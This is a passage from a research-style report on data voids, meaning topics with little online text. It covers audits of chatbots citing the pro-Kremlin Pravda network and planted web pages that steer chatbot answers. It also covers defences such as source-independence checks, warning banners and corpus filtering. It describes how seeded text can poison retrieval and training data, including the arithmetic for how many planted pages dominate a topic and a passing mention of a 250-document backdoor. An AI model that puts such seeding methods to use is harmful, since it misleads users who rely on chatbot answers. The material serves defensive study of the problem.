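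Suzgun and colleagues found that the six chatbots they tested averaged 79% accuracy on questions from the BBC's Hindi service, compared with 89% to 91% for its other regional services. Every question came from a Hindi article that was already online, so there was no data void in the strict sense. Yet the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English sources they found often gave different details. A planted page could influence answers in this situation almost as much as in a true void, because accurate local reporting has no effect if the chatbot never retrieves it.

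In an audit in June and July 2026, Nguyen and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews how doctors diagnose depression, where to turn with suicidal thoughts and which sources of mental health information to trust. The questions were in English and six other languages, including Nepali and Twi, a language of Ghana. ChatGPT gave an average of 17.5 sources in English but 4.3 in Twi, and a third of its Twi answers had no sources.

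Scarcity of text cannot fully explain such gaps. ChatGPT also gave no sources in 23% of its Japanese answers, although Japanese text is abundant, and Google gave none in 30% of its Hindi answers. Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources per answer in every language.

The sources were also rarely local. Only 3.3% of the links in Twi and Nepali answers led to sites with the national web ending, such as .gh for Ghana, compared with 38% in Japanese and Spanish. When the researchers also counted pages whose addresses suggested the right language, the share for Twi rose from 2.5% to 37.6%. Most of these additional pages were therefore translations on international sites, which can explain depression well but may not list a crisis line that works in Accra.

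It is unclear how likely a chatbot would be to cite a planted page in Twi, because none of these studies planted a page in a small language and then asked about it. The preference for the question's language would move the page up the rankings, and few Ghanaian sites would compete with it. But the results for Swahili suggest that models cite documents in small languages less reliably. The chatbot would probably also find reliable English pages on a subject such as depression, though far fewer on a clinic in Kumasi.

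## The Pravda network: planted text or missing text

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin articles in at least 46 languages. It has published millions of pages, which makes it the closest thing to a large real-world test of whether seeded text can change chatbots' answers. Researchers agree that chatbots sometimes cite these pages. Some think this is because the network has deliberately planted its claims in chatbots, while others think chatbots use its pages only when they find nothing better.

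### How the network operates

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 and counted 193 sites. According to Riddle, an online journal about Russia, a Crimean company called TigerWeb runs it. The company's head, Yevgeny Shevchenko, used to work for the firm that maintains the regional government's websites. Later counts include about 150 sites in Sadeghi (2025), *AI and Data Voids*, and more than 400 in NL Times' *Russian disinformation network infects AI chatbots, Dutch investigation finds*.

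The sites publish no original articles. Källkritikbyrån's *Så infiltrerar ryska propagandasidor AI-chattbottar i Norden* (2025), a joint report by fact-checkers from four Nordic countries, describes how the sites copy material from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels, often in poor machine translation. Some sites post up to 650 articles an hour. According to one estimate from February 2025, 97 sites published 20,273 articles in 48 hours. That rate would produce 3.7 million articles a year, close to the widely quoted figure of 3.6 million for 2024, which may also be an extrapolation. A year's output would equal about 0.17% of the pages that Common Crawl collected in June 2026.

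The idea that the network writes for machines is an inference. *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, by the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit organisation, reports that the sites were so hard for people to use that their main purpose seemed to be feeding automated systems. The pace of publication also suggests this, since nobody could read 650 articles an hour. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, a pro-Kremlin propagandist, told a round table in Moscow that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark is good evidence that propagandists had thought of the method, but weak evidence of what TigerWeb intended.

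The network probably began with a purpose other than influencing chatbots. Its forerunner, Crimea News, dates from 2010. Baltic Sentinel's *The Kremlin Has Infiltrated Western Chatbots, Including ChatGPT* dates the start of the present network to spring 2022, a month after the European Union blocked Russian state media and several months before ChatGPT came out. Republishing banned articles at new addresses would have been reason enough to build it. The operators may have started targeting chatbots later, or may have carried on as before.

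### The audits side by side

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, made the network famous in March 2025, when it reported that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. In October, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) put the figure at 5% for four chatbots. That month, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), counted how often chatbots cited Russian state sources of any kind. Journalists ran smaller tests in the Nordic languages and, for Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), in Latvian and Russian.

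| Audit | Questions | Chatbots | What the testers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, in English | 10 | Answers that repeated the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13, in English | 4 | Answers that confirmed the claim, and answers that cited a Pravda site | 5% confirmed it, 8% cited a Pravda site |
| Maristany de las Casas | 15, in five languages | 4 | Answers that cited Russian state-attributed sources | 18%, with two Pravda links in 300 answers |
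| Källkritikbyrån | 12, in four Nordic languages | 3 | False claims and Pravda links, without a total | Mostly rejected the claims, with some Pravda links |
| Re:Baltica | 4, in Latvian and Russian | 5 | Kremlin-linked sources | Pravda links in three answers, all in Latvian |

The German broadcaster NDR also found little in 2026, with the network cited in 2 of 30 queries.

### Why the rates differ

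NewsGuard puts each false claim to a chatbot in three ways: as an innocent question, as a leading question, and as a request from someone who wants to spread the claim. With 15 claims and ten chatbots, that makes 450 answers. DW, a German broadcaster, reports that the chatbots confirmed the claim in a third of them, gave the facts in fewer than half, and refused to answer in the rest. NewsGuard defends the loaded prompts in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, saying that some real users have an agenda.

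Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its coding rules. They also say NewsGuard grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Outsiders cannot check the second objection without the answers, and it fits poorly with DW's breakdown, which counts the factual answers separately.

Alyukov and colleagues worded their question more neutrally than NewsGuard did. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?" The Ukrainian president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, but Militarnyi's *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* reports that six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it and told the chatbot to begin its answer with "yes" or "no".

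In the ISD study, chatbots cited Russian state sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to prompts that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian position. The most loaded wording roughly doubled the citation rate. A similar effect on false claims would explain only part of the gap between 5% and 33%.

The choice of systems probably explains some of the rest. NewsGuard's ten included smaller services such as Pi and Le Chat, while Alyukov and colleagues tested four of the most widely used chatbots. The date may matter too, because they ran their test on 22 April 2025, almost seven weeks after Axios reported NewsGuard's findings in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). By then, companies had had time to react, and coverage of the audit had added competing text about several of the claims. Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard,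 reports that by May some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian claims from other sources.

The two audits' results are closer on how often chatbots cited Pravda pages. Baltic Sentinel reports that chatbots did so 56 times in NewsGuard's audit. If each citation was in a separate answer, about 12% of NewsGuard's 450 answers cited Pravda, compared with 8% in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues.

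### Narrow claims and well-known ones

Alyukov and colleagues took five of their 13 questions from NewsGuard. Three others were about well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked, such as whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine. The last five were based on specific stories from Pravda sites, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 laboratories developing such weapons in Armenia. The researchers put every question to four instances of each chatbot in both Manchester and Bern, so each question produced 32 answers.

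| Type of question | Answers | Answers that cited a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Claims modelled on Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

None of the 96 answers about the well-known claims cited a Pravda site, as the data-void explanation predicts. About ten would have if chatbots had cited these sites as often for the well-known claims as for the others. But the 96 answers come from only three questions, and Copilot, which produced nearly all the Pravda citations in the study, gave only 24 of them. The evidence is therefore weaker than the study's total of 416 answers suggests.

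Of the 34 answers that cited the network, four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. About two-thirds of the other 30 either carried a warning that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, and a third presented it as one side of conflicting reports. Only one answer included a warning that the Pravda site itself was a source of disinformation.

Scarcity explains the Pravda citations better than it explains the false answers. Of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim, 17 did not cite a Pravda link in support. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21, whereas Copilot gave almost all the Pravda citations. The chatbots may have taken the other falsehoods from different websites, learned them in training or made them up. Alyukov and colleagues think invention is unlikely because several chatbots confirmed the same claims. However, the questions called for "yes" or "no",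 so two chatbots could easily make the same mistake independently.

An earlier audit, *Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024), also found errors without many Kremlin sources. In October 2023 the researchers put 28 questions about the war to Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat, four times each. Depending on the chatbot, between 27% and 44% of answers did not fully match the judgement of three experts, even though Kremlin-affiliated outlets made up less than 1% of Perplexity's references. When the same chatbot was asked the same question again, the accuracy of its answers could differ in more than half of the comparisons between runs. Tests that ask each question once, as the ISD study did, can therefore give quite different results when repeated.

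### Nordic and Baltic languages

In April 2025, the Nordic fact-checkers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot 12 questions in Finnish, Swedish, Norwegian and Danish. The chatbots usually recognised and rejected the propaganda, even when asked loaded questions such as "Why did Ukraine start the war against Russia?" None of Gemini's answers linked to a Pravda site. The fact-checkers concluded that the chatbots repeated propaganda and cited the network less often than in NewsGuard's English test.

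A separate warm-up question asked for recent news from the network's site for each country, and all three chatbots provided it in all four languages. ChatGPT sometimes warned that the site was pro-Russian. Because the question named the site, this result shows that the chatbots could reach its pages, but it is weak evidence of what other users would see.

The clearest failure concerned a claim by Russian media that a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025 had killed a Danish F-16 instructor. Denmark's defence minister denied this on X within the month. When the fact-checkers asked in Danish in April whether a Dane had died in Kryvyi Rih, Copilot answered yes and cited only the network's Danish site. It also answered yes in Swedish, but linked to the Romanian edition of Newsweek, which relied partly on anonymous accounts on X. ChatGPT replied that reports conflicted.

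According to Sadeghi, searches for the supposed pilot's name, Jepp Hansen, had previously turned up little more than an obscure 19th-century emigrant. The name was therefore a data void until the hoax filled it. The Swedish answer shows that a chatbot could produce the same falsehood without the Pravda network.

A chatbot may also cite the network when asked about a well-covered event. Finnish and Russian media had reported extensively on a child who walked across the border from Finland into Russia. ChatGPT still linked to Pravda sites when asked about the case in Finnish, Danish and Norwegian, though not in Swedish. Its answers at first agreed with Finnish reporting. When the fact-checkers repeated the question in Danish in May, the answer was closer to the Russian version and mentioned the boy's dissatisfaction with life in Finland.

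Sadeghi presents the Nordic test as evidence that chatbots are especially likely to cite the network in languages with little reliable text. The fact-checkers' own conclusion does not support this, and they did not ask the same questions in English. The ISD study compared languages, but only large ones. Russian state sources appeared in 9 of 60 answers each in German and French, and in 12 of 60 each in Spanish and Italian.

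Re:Baltica's Latvian test fits the idea better. In September 2025 its journalists asked five chatbots four questions about Kremlin narratives, in Latvian and Russian. The Russian answers cited the most Kremlin-linked sources, including the news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti, but every Pravda link that Re:Baltica mentions came from a Latvian answer. One likely reason is that a chatbot searching in Russian can find the original articles, while the network's translations compete with fewer articles in Latvian. With only 40 answers in total, the difference could also be due to chance. The links did not necessarily change the answers. Grok cited two Pravda articles about a resurgence of fascism in the Baltic states but, like the other four chatbots, said there was no evidence of one.

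The Estonian case is weaker evidence about the network than its frequent mention suggests. Baltic Sentinel reports that a journalist from the newspaper Postimees asked ChatGPT about two Estonian figures, one of whom was accused of treason. ChatGPT repeatedly cited TASS, which supplies many of the network's articles, but did not cite a Pravda site. The article does not give the number of questions. ChatGPT denied using the network's Estonian site, but a chatbot's description of its own sources is not reliable evidence of whether it used a site.

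### Russian claims on other websites

Counting Pravda links can miss most of the propaganda that reaches a chatbot. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) collected search results on 20 pro-Kremlin narratives in nine languages. Trained coders read 2,183 of the pages and judged that 18% supported the narrative, ranging from 8% of the Hindi results to 36% of the Russian ones. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the supporting pages, because mainstream outlets had published many of them. In the ISD study, ChatGPT responded to prompts in Italian, Spanish and German by citing an Azerbaijani website's repost of an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT.

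A source may not need millions of articles to be cited on a narrow subject. The British think tank Demos tested five models in English, German and French on 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force, founded in 2021. One claim was that Ukraine was using dead soldiers in meat products. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the models treated the material favourably in 16.6% of answers, rejected or debunked claims in 52%, and discussed the subject without telling the user about the sanctioned source in 30.9%. Other sites may have copied the claims, so the models may not have relied only on the group's own ten articles. OpenAI replied that its model in the test had been available only to developers and had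 since been retired.

Newer results for widely used chatbots are more encouraging. In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 English questions about 15 recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, compared with fewer than half in NewsGuard's March 2025 audit. Chatbots may have improved, but unlike the audit, the new test did not include requests to spread a claim and was not limited to Pravda stories.

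Unlike the other audits, NPR's also compared the chatbots with ordinary search. Chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, while the AI summaries above the results did so more often. Chatbots and search engines linked to state-aligned media at largely similar rates.

### Where the two explanations part

Those who speak of LLM grooming also accept that data voids matter. Sadeghi argues that chatbots handle famous events such as the Bucha massacre well but fail where credible coverage is thin. Alyukov and colleagues found the same pattern. She says propagandists exploit this by publishing so much that some of it will be the only available answer to an obscure question. If she is right, chatbots citing the network only on narrow claims would be a sign that the strategy works.

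Alyukov and colleagues reply that successful grooming should also affect answers to broad questions. They add that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered it. They also warn that the people who run Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate the campaigns' influence, partly to justify their budgets.

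The pattern of citations cannot show whether the operators meant to fill data voids, because a network that copies indiscriminately will fill them too. When the network translates everything, its output includes stories that no other outlet has covered, and people who search for those stories find its pages.

A claim can be planted and also lack other coverage. No newspaper had written about 13 Pentagon laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia, so when pro-Kremlin sources invented that detail, they created a data void, which the network's pages filled. The case of the Finnish child differs because the event was real and reliable reports existed, though perhaps not in Danish. More reporting in Danish would help in that case, but reporters could not have written about the Armenian laboratories before pro-Kremlin sources invented them.

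The researchers also mean different things by success. Supporters of the grooming theory, including Newport and Jankowicz (2025) in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, are mainly concerned with training, but most of the evidence comes from chatbots that can search. The story about the Danish pilot was only three months old when Copilot repeated it with a link, so Copilot almost certainly found it through search. An answer without a link is harder to explain, because the testers could not see what the model had learned.

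The network publishes enough for an effect through training to be plausible. NewsGuard counted 207 false claims on its sites. If one article in 20 repeated one of them, each claim would appear in an average of about 870 articles a year, more than the 250 documents that installed a backdoor in the experiment described earlier. But many of those articles would be copies or translations of one another, spread over dozens of languages, and developers' filters would remove some of them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* raises the possibility that links on Wikipedia give the claims another way into training data. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found 1,900 links to the network in 44 language editions, but 1,502 were in the Russian and Ukrainian ones.

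Testing models without web search comes closer to measuring what they learned in training. The Institute of the Estonian Language put 75 questions in three languages to 60 models, and Desmarais (2026) reports that it judged all four models from the French company Mistral likely to use Russian propaganda. AI Directory's *Estonia benchmark ranks AI models resisting Russian propaganda* reports that the models had to answer without searching and that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 94.9 out of 100. Models therefore differ widely in what they say from training alone. The scores do not show whether the weaker models learned propaganda from Pravda sites, RT or ordinary Russian websites.

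Training two otherwise identical models, one with the network's pages and one without, would isolate the network's effect. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for 34 European languages whose developers removed the network's sites from the training text. They did not train a comparison model with the sites left in, and they had not yet tested their model for political bias, so the effect of the removal is unknown.

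### An estimate of half a million answers a month

The American Sunlight Project has tried to work out how many people encounter such answers. It estimates that chatbots give users in the European Union at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine each month. The calculation has four steps:

1. Multiply the share of people in each country who use chatbots for news by the country's population, which assumes one visit per person per month.
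2. Use Google Trends, which compares the popularity of search terms, to estimate what share of these visits concern Ukraine.
3. Multiply by the average number of prompts in a chatbot visit.
4. Take 18% of the resulting answers, the rate from the ISD study.

The first step probably gives too low a number, as the organisation points out, because people who get news from chatbots probably do so more than once a month. But it also applies a survey percentage to whole populations, including small children, which pushes the number up. The second step could be too high or too low. Google Trends shows only how popular a term is relative to others, so the share for Ukraine depends on which terms are compared. People may also ask chatbots about different things than they search for on Google.

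The biggest problem is the last step. The 18% covers every kind of Russian state-attributed source, and two-thirds of the prompts used to measure it were biased or malicious. Dividing 504,060 by 0.18 gives about 2.8 million answers about Ukraine a month. Applying the 11% rate for neutral questions to that total lowers the estimate to about 308,000. The ISD study found only two Pravda links in 300 answers, so the same method gives at most about 19,000 answers a month that cite the network.

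Even those answers don't necessarily contain a false claim, because the ISD study also counted citations in answers that rejected the Russian position. The estimate is best read as a rough guess at how many answers link to Russian state sources. It does not measure how many people the network has misled.

A better estimate would start with what people actually ask. Google told NPR that the questions in its test were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. That is plausible for a question about one Ukrainian monastery, but outsiders can't check it. Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots. Such data could show how many users ask about biological laboratories in Armenia without first reading about them on a Pravda site.

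## Ways to detect, fill and guard data voids

Accurate text written in advance can fill a data void only if someone foresees the subject. Protecting users from invented claims, such as the one about laboratories in Armenia, depends on telling them when sources are scarce and on keeping planted text out of training data and search results.

### Signals that sources are few or related

Software could check whether a chatbot's sources are independent by grouping pages that share an owner or long runs of words, counting the groups and looking up the age of each domain. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about Ulvexa, the invented supplement, with links to two month-old sites that belong to the seller and three blogs that copy a paragraph from one of those sites. The five links would count as one independent source. Waight and colleagues already used shared five-word sequences to find copied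 state media in a training corpus, but the error rate of such a check on chatbot answers is unknown.

Each of these signals can miss planted text. Checking domain age would not have flagged any of the 20 pages that Guerra and colleagues put on their established site, which were also the most successful. Shared wording reveals copies but not paraphrases, which a language model can write easily. Counting independent domains would catch a lone planted page, but Guerra and colleagues, who tested only single pages, expect that a campaign using several domains could create the appearance of corroboration.

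An honest page can trigger every one of these signals. If a retired teacher publishes the only history of a village on a new website, the count is the same as for Ulvexa. The signals can justify telling a user that there is only one source, but not that the source is wrong.

Outsiders who want to run such checks need to know which pages a chatbot retrieved, including those it did not cite. Of the three chatbots that Guerra and colleagues tested, only ChatGPT exposed this information. Its interface also revealed detailed internal search queries, which the researchers reported to OpenAI as a vulnerability because an attacker could use them. Hiding such records would make it harder to plan attacks but also to run independent audits.

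### How erratic Google's banners were

Google has had three warning banners for search results: for poor matches, rapidly changing results and results of doubtful quality. The quality warning is the most relevant to planted text, but it was very rare in the results that Robertson and colleagues collected. In June 2024, they reran 301 queries that had produced it the previous October, repeating each 73 times, about four and a half hours apart. The banner appeared every time for 40 queries, only sometimes for 90 and never for 166. The other five returned no results. Shortly afterwards, the banner disappeared from the results they collected.

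The researchers looked for a rule behind the 90 inconsistent cases. In 25 of them, the banner appeared whenever, and only when, one particular page was present. Combinations of up to three pages could account for 67 of the cases, but there are so many possible combinations that some of these matches may be coincidences.

The banner was easy to avoid. Google lets users restrict a search to one website, and people share links to such searches on social media. None of the restricted searches in the study produced the low-quality banner, even when every result came from Natural News, a site with a quality score of zero. People who follow these links may not realise that someone else has limited the results to one site.

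Improved search results probably do not explain why Google stopped using the banner in August 2024. Among queries that had produced the banner in both earlier rounds, average site quality on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.627 with the banner and 0.619 after it was gone.

Robertson and colleagues also trained models to detect low-quality voids. The best one used a graph linking each query to the websites in its results. On test data, it found 78% of the queries with banners, compared with 57% for a model that used only the query's wording. At a strict confidence setting, the graph model identified 58 times as many voids as Google had marked in the first round and 29 times as many in the second.

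Those multiples are uncertain because the model learned from Google's erratic banners. In the second round, 74 queries produced a banner for the first time, and the model's 1,000 most confident predictions included only 15 of them. A simpler rule, which flagged results with an average site quality of 0.5 or less, found voids at a similar rate, between 0.63% and 0.83% of queries. But that rule needs rated sites, and in the first round only about 890,000 of the 1.4 million queries returned even one outside social media. A seeder's new domain would have no rating.

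Robertson and colleagues cite research in which warning banners generally helped people judge poor or biased results, but they also cite a study in which warnings about sources of unknown reputation slightly reduced trust in accurate ones. In a small language, many genuine sites have no established reputation.

### Warnings and refusals from chatbots

Chatbots can say when they find nothing, as ChatGPT usually did before Guerra and colleagues published their pages. Once a page was online, only about a quarter of the answers that used or cited it included a warning.

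It is less clear how often chatbots decline to answer when they find only one weak source. Guerra and colleagues put every response without the planted content into one category, whether the chatbot had refused, answered from other pages or made something up.

Requiring chatbots to refuse when they find only one source would keep many planted pages out of their answers. It would also deny answers to people who ask about small places or in small languages, who have the fewest alternatives. A less harmful option is to answer and describe the evidence: "The only page I found about Ulvexa belongs to the company that sells it." The user then learns what a page of search results might have revealed, and if the page is accurate, the warning has only added a sentence to the answer.

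### When looking it up raises belief

Media literacy advocates often recommend opening new tabs to look for confirmation or debunking, according to Nieman Lab. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested this advice in five experiments with people in the United States. Participants rated popular recent news articles as true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. Six professional fact-checkers assessed the same articles, and the researchers used their most common verdict as the standard.

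In the first and fifth experiments, the researchers compared people who searched, or were encouraged to search, with a separate group. In the others, the same people rated an article before and after being encouraged to search.

| Experiment | Rise in "true" ratings for false articles | Rise in "true" ratings for true articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, within 48 hours of publication | 5.7 points | 7.2 points |
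| 2. Same people before and after, within 48 hours | 7.1 points | 2.1 points (not significant) |
| 3. The second experiment's articles, three to six months later | 6.6 points | 4.7 points |
| 4. Articles about COVID-19, within 72 hours | 6.7 points | 3 points (not significant) |
| 5. Separate groups, with a required Google search | 10.7 points | 15 points |

The before-and-after experiments are weaker evidence, because people might change their ratings simply from being asked again. The two experiments with separate groups avoid this problem, and they found an effect in the same direction. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false or misleading".

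In the third experiment, fact-checkers had months to respond, yet searching still increased belief by about as much, which suggests that data voids may not correct themselves. The COVID-19 result also shows that heavy coverage of a subject doesn't necessarily protect people from a particular false story about it.

In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded each participant's top ten Google results. Belief in the false article rose mainly among people who saw poorer sources. Those whose results came only from very reliable sites were neither more nor less likely to believe it than people who had not searched. This comparison cannot prove that the results caused the difference, because people's search terms partly determined what they saw.

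Searches that used a false article's own wording were more likely to return unreliable sources. About 9% of queries were the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other queries. Excluding the original article from the results reduced the figures to 57% and 18%. One article claimed that COVID policies could cause an "engineered famine". Of the searches about it that included the phrase "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable source, compared with none of those that included "famine" without "engineered" before it.

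People should therefore search for the underlying event in ordinary words and leave out the article's distinctive phrase. This works for a famine but not for Ulvexa, since any search without the name misses the product. It makes more sense to find out who sells the supplement and what is in it, then look up the ingredients. These experiments tested Google Search, so the size of the effect may differ for chatbots. Searching also increased belief in true articles, so a general warning against looking things up would be a mistake.

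Guerra and colleagues recommend asking chatbots short, sceptical questions that do not invite the model to search more broadly. When they added a request to prioritise newer discussions, the planted page appeared for only three more of the 56 topics in Gemini and two more in Sonar Pro, with no change in ChatGPT. They concluded that they had no simple protection to offer users.

### What it costs to write first or last

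Google tries to rank misleading or harmful pages lower, according to Assembly Fellowship (2020), but this achieves little if there are no better pages to rank above them. Golebiewski and boyd similarly argue that problematic queries keep returning bad results until someone publishes good pages that add context or outrank the bad ones.

The formula s/(s + n), which gives the seeded share of the documents about a claim, treats planted and accurate text alike. If there are already n accurate documents, a seeder who wants a share p needs:

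s = n·p/(1 − p)

To make up 90% of the pages on a topic, the seeder must publish nine for every accurate one. That means 45 pages if five accurate ones exist, and 450 if 50 do. The same ratio applies to anyone who adds accurate pages later. If 250 seeded pages are already online, reducing their share to 10% takes 2,250 accurate ones, which is more than a village history society will write.

When a chatbot searches the web, a single accurate page may counterbalance a planted one if it reaches the model. A correction can therefore help search-connected chatbots even if it is too late, or too small, to change what models learn in training. In that case, the correction's rank in search results matters more than the total number of corrections.

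### A simulated contest over search results

Mannino, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Data Void Exploits*, built a way to track who is ahead in such a contest and then simulated it. Their measure adds up the inverse ranks of each side's pages:

score = 1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + …

A page ranked first contributes 1, a page ranked second 0.5 and a page ranked tenth 0.1. The five pages ranked sixth to tenth contribute 0.65 in total, less than a single page ranked first.

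To test the measure on a real case, the researchers reconstructed old Google results for "Nellie Ohr" by searching for pages published up to successive dates. Ohr was little known until 2017, when her name began to appear in stories meant to discredit the investigation into Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and Russia. The researchers used ChatGPT-3.5 to label each page as supporting these stories, debunking them or irrelevant, and then checked the labels. Supporting pages dominated early on, then the lead switched between the two sides several times before the results settled after about two years. The debunking pages scored highest when searches for the name peaked and major newspapers were covering the story. The reconstruction is approximate because search engines may have lost or misdated some old pages.

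For the simulation, Mannino and colleagues used Wikipedia as a small model of the web. They chose pairs of opposing subjects, such as rationalism and empiricism, and arbitrarily called one side the disinformer and the other the mitigator, the side that corrects. Each side's supply was the set of pages that linked to its subject but not to the other. They removed all these pages to create a void, then let each side restore one page per turn.

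A page's position depended equally on how well it matched the search terms and on its PageRank, a measure of prominence based on links from other pages. More prominent pages cost more to add. The mitigator could choose pages at random, start with the most prominent ones, or balance prominence and relevance against cost.

Starting with the most prominent pages beat the other methods 95% of the time in the first half of the contest, while the random method did best only 3% of the time. The balanced method required fewer resources at first but had less effect. When the researchers applied the three methods to the Ohr pages, the order in which the real debunking pages had appeared did about as well as the random method. They think this is because the publishers had not coordinated.

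The results at full strength, with every page restored, show how little the number of pages can matter:

| Disinformer and mitigator | Pages on each side | Final scores |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative and procedural programming languages | 32 and 39 | 3.04 and 1.36 |
| Optimism and pessimism | 119 and 133 | 3.42 and 2.69 |
| Rationalism and empiricism | 58 and 117 | 3.04 and 2.70 |
| Classical and Keynesian economics | 240 and 90 | 1.41 and 4.97 |

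In all four contests, the side with fewer pages finished ahead. A better method could give a weak mitigator an early lead, but it could not make up for a poor supply of pages.

The simulation's design explains part of this result, because PageRank supplies half of each page's ranking score and adding pages in order of PageRank was therefore bound to do well. But Guerra and colleagues' experiment independently supports the result, since a site's visibility had the largest effect there too. The simulation also assumes that the mitigator already knows which search terms to contest. Mannino and colleagues argue that this is often realistic because the false story is already circulating in closed groups, but the assumption would not hold for a supplement that a seller mentions only in a parents' forum.

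The researchers ran a second contest in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as "Ben Affleck, directed, Argo". Search engines use such graphs to answer questions directly, and software predicts missing facts from related ones. Each side added supporting triples to make its own answer rank higher. The mitigator benefited from adding the most relevant triples first when it had strong ones, but in two of the four contests its triples were too weak for any method to make much difference.

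The practical advice for someone facing a new void is to get one page onto a prominent site before writing many for obscure ones. Mannino and colleagues suggest that fact-checkers form consortia, link to one another's pages and seek support from well-known organisations. These steps take time and influence that a local historian may not have.

### Who can write the missing text

Newsrooms have established websites and people who check facts, so they can fill a void quickly once they know about it. They can also prepare for predictable voids by publishing plain accounts of local officials, institutions and places in advance. A short, accurate biography of Nellie Ohr published in 2016 would have given search engines something to return besides the later conspiracy theory about her.

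Filling data voids in a small language depends on whether any institution regularly writes in it. In Greenland, the government and the newspaper Sermitsiaq both do. Polar Journal's *Greenlandic AI translator inspires small languages around the world* (2024) reports that the law requires the government to publish its texts in both Danish and Greenlandic, and that Sermitsiaq has published every article in both languages since 1958. In practice, however, legal documents are often in Danish and translation can be uneven, according to Eurac Research's *Greenland*.

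Translation is expensive for a country with as few people as Greenland. Sermitsiaq worked with a company called Media Catch to build an automatic translator, but kept all its human translators. It is important to have people who can read and check the output, because unchecked machine translation ruined the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Translated articles help most when they cover Greenland itself, because a translation about Paris adds little that a model could not learn from French or English text.

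Governments usually have the most money for this work, but they also have an interest in how people describe them. A ministry helps its citizens when it fills a void about vaccine schedules, but if it fills one about its own leaders, it may be doing what Waight and colleagues found in Chinese. A language community is safer with several independent publishers than with a single well-funded one. Those publishers also need to keep at least some pages free to read, because crawlers will miss pages behind a paywall.

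### Blocking sources and reviewing text

Developers can exclude known propaganda sites from a corpus, as TildeOpen's developers did with the Pravda network. Blocking a site takes little effort, but copies of its text remain on other sites, as happened with Chinese state-coordinated media. Blocking a whole site can also remove too much. In many small languages, a developer who rejected Bible publishers and Wikimedia projects as unrepresentative would have little text left.

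Stricter quality filters have the same problem. Suppose a language has 1,000 genuine pages and 100 planted ones, so 9.1% of its pages are planted. A filter that removes 600 genuine pages and 90 planted ones cuts the planted share to 2.4%. But if 300 subjects each had only one genuine page, about 180 of them would have none left, and the next planted page on any of those subjects would have no genuine page to compete with.

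The filter may also remove the wrong pages. A language model can write tidy, grammatical text in many languages, while genuine pages may have unusual spelling or mix two languages. If the filter removed 600 genuine pages but only 20 planted ones, the planted share would rise to 16.7%. How strict the filter should be also differs between languages, as Penedo and colleagues found for Swahili and Hindi.

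Native speakers can recognise genuine text that an automatic filter would reject, and they may spot a false story about their own town. Reviewing is slow, but the smallest languages have little text to review. At one minute per document, a speaker could read 1,000 documents in about 17 hours, and about three-quarters of the entries in FineWeb2 have 1,000 documents or fewer. The 832,000 Welsh documents would take nearly 14,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. For languages of that size, speakers can only check samples and the sites that supply the most text.

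Speakers can also build a corpus from books, newspapers and recordings whose origin they know. This avoids the errors of automatic language identification and makes it harder for an outsider to insert text unnoticed. However, it takes skilled labour, and the corpus may reflect the interests and mistakes of a small group of contributors. How well a community-built corpus protects a model from planted claims is still unknown.

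### Closing the Greenlandic Wikipedia

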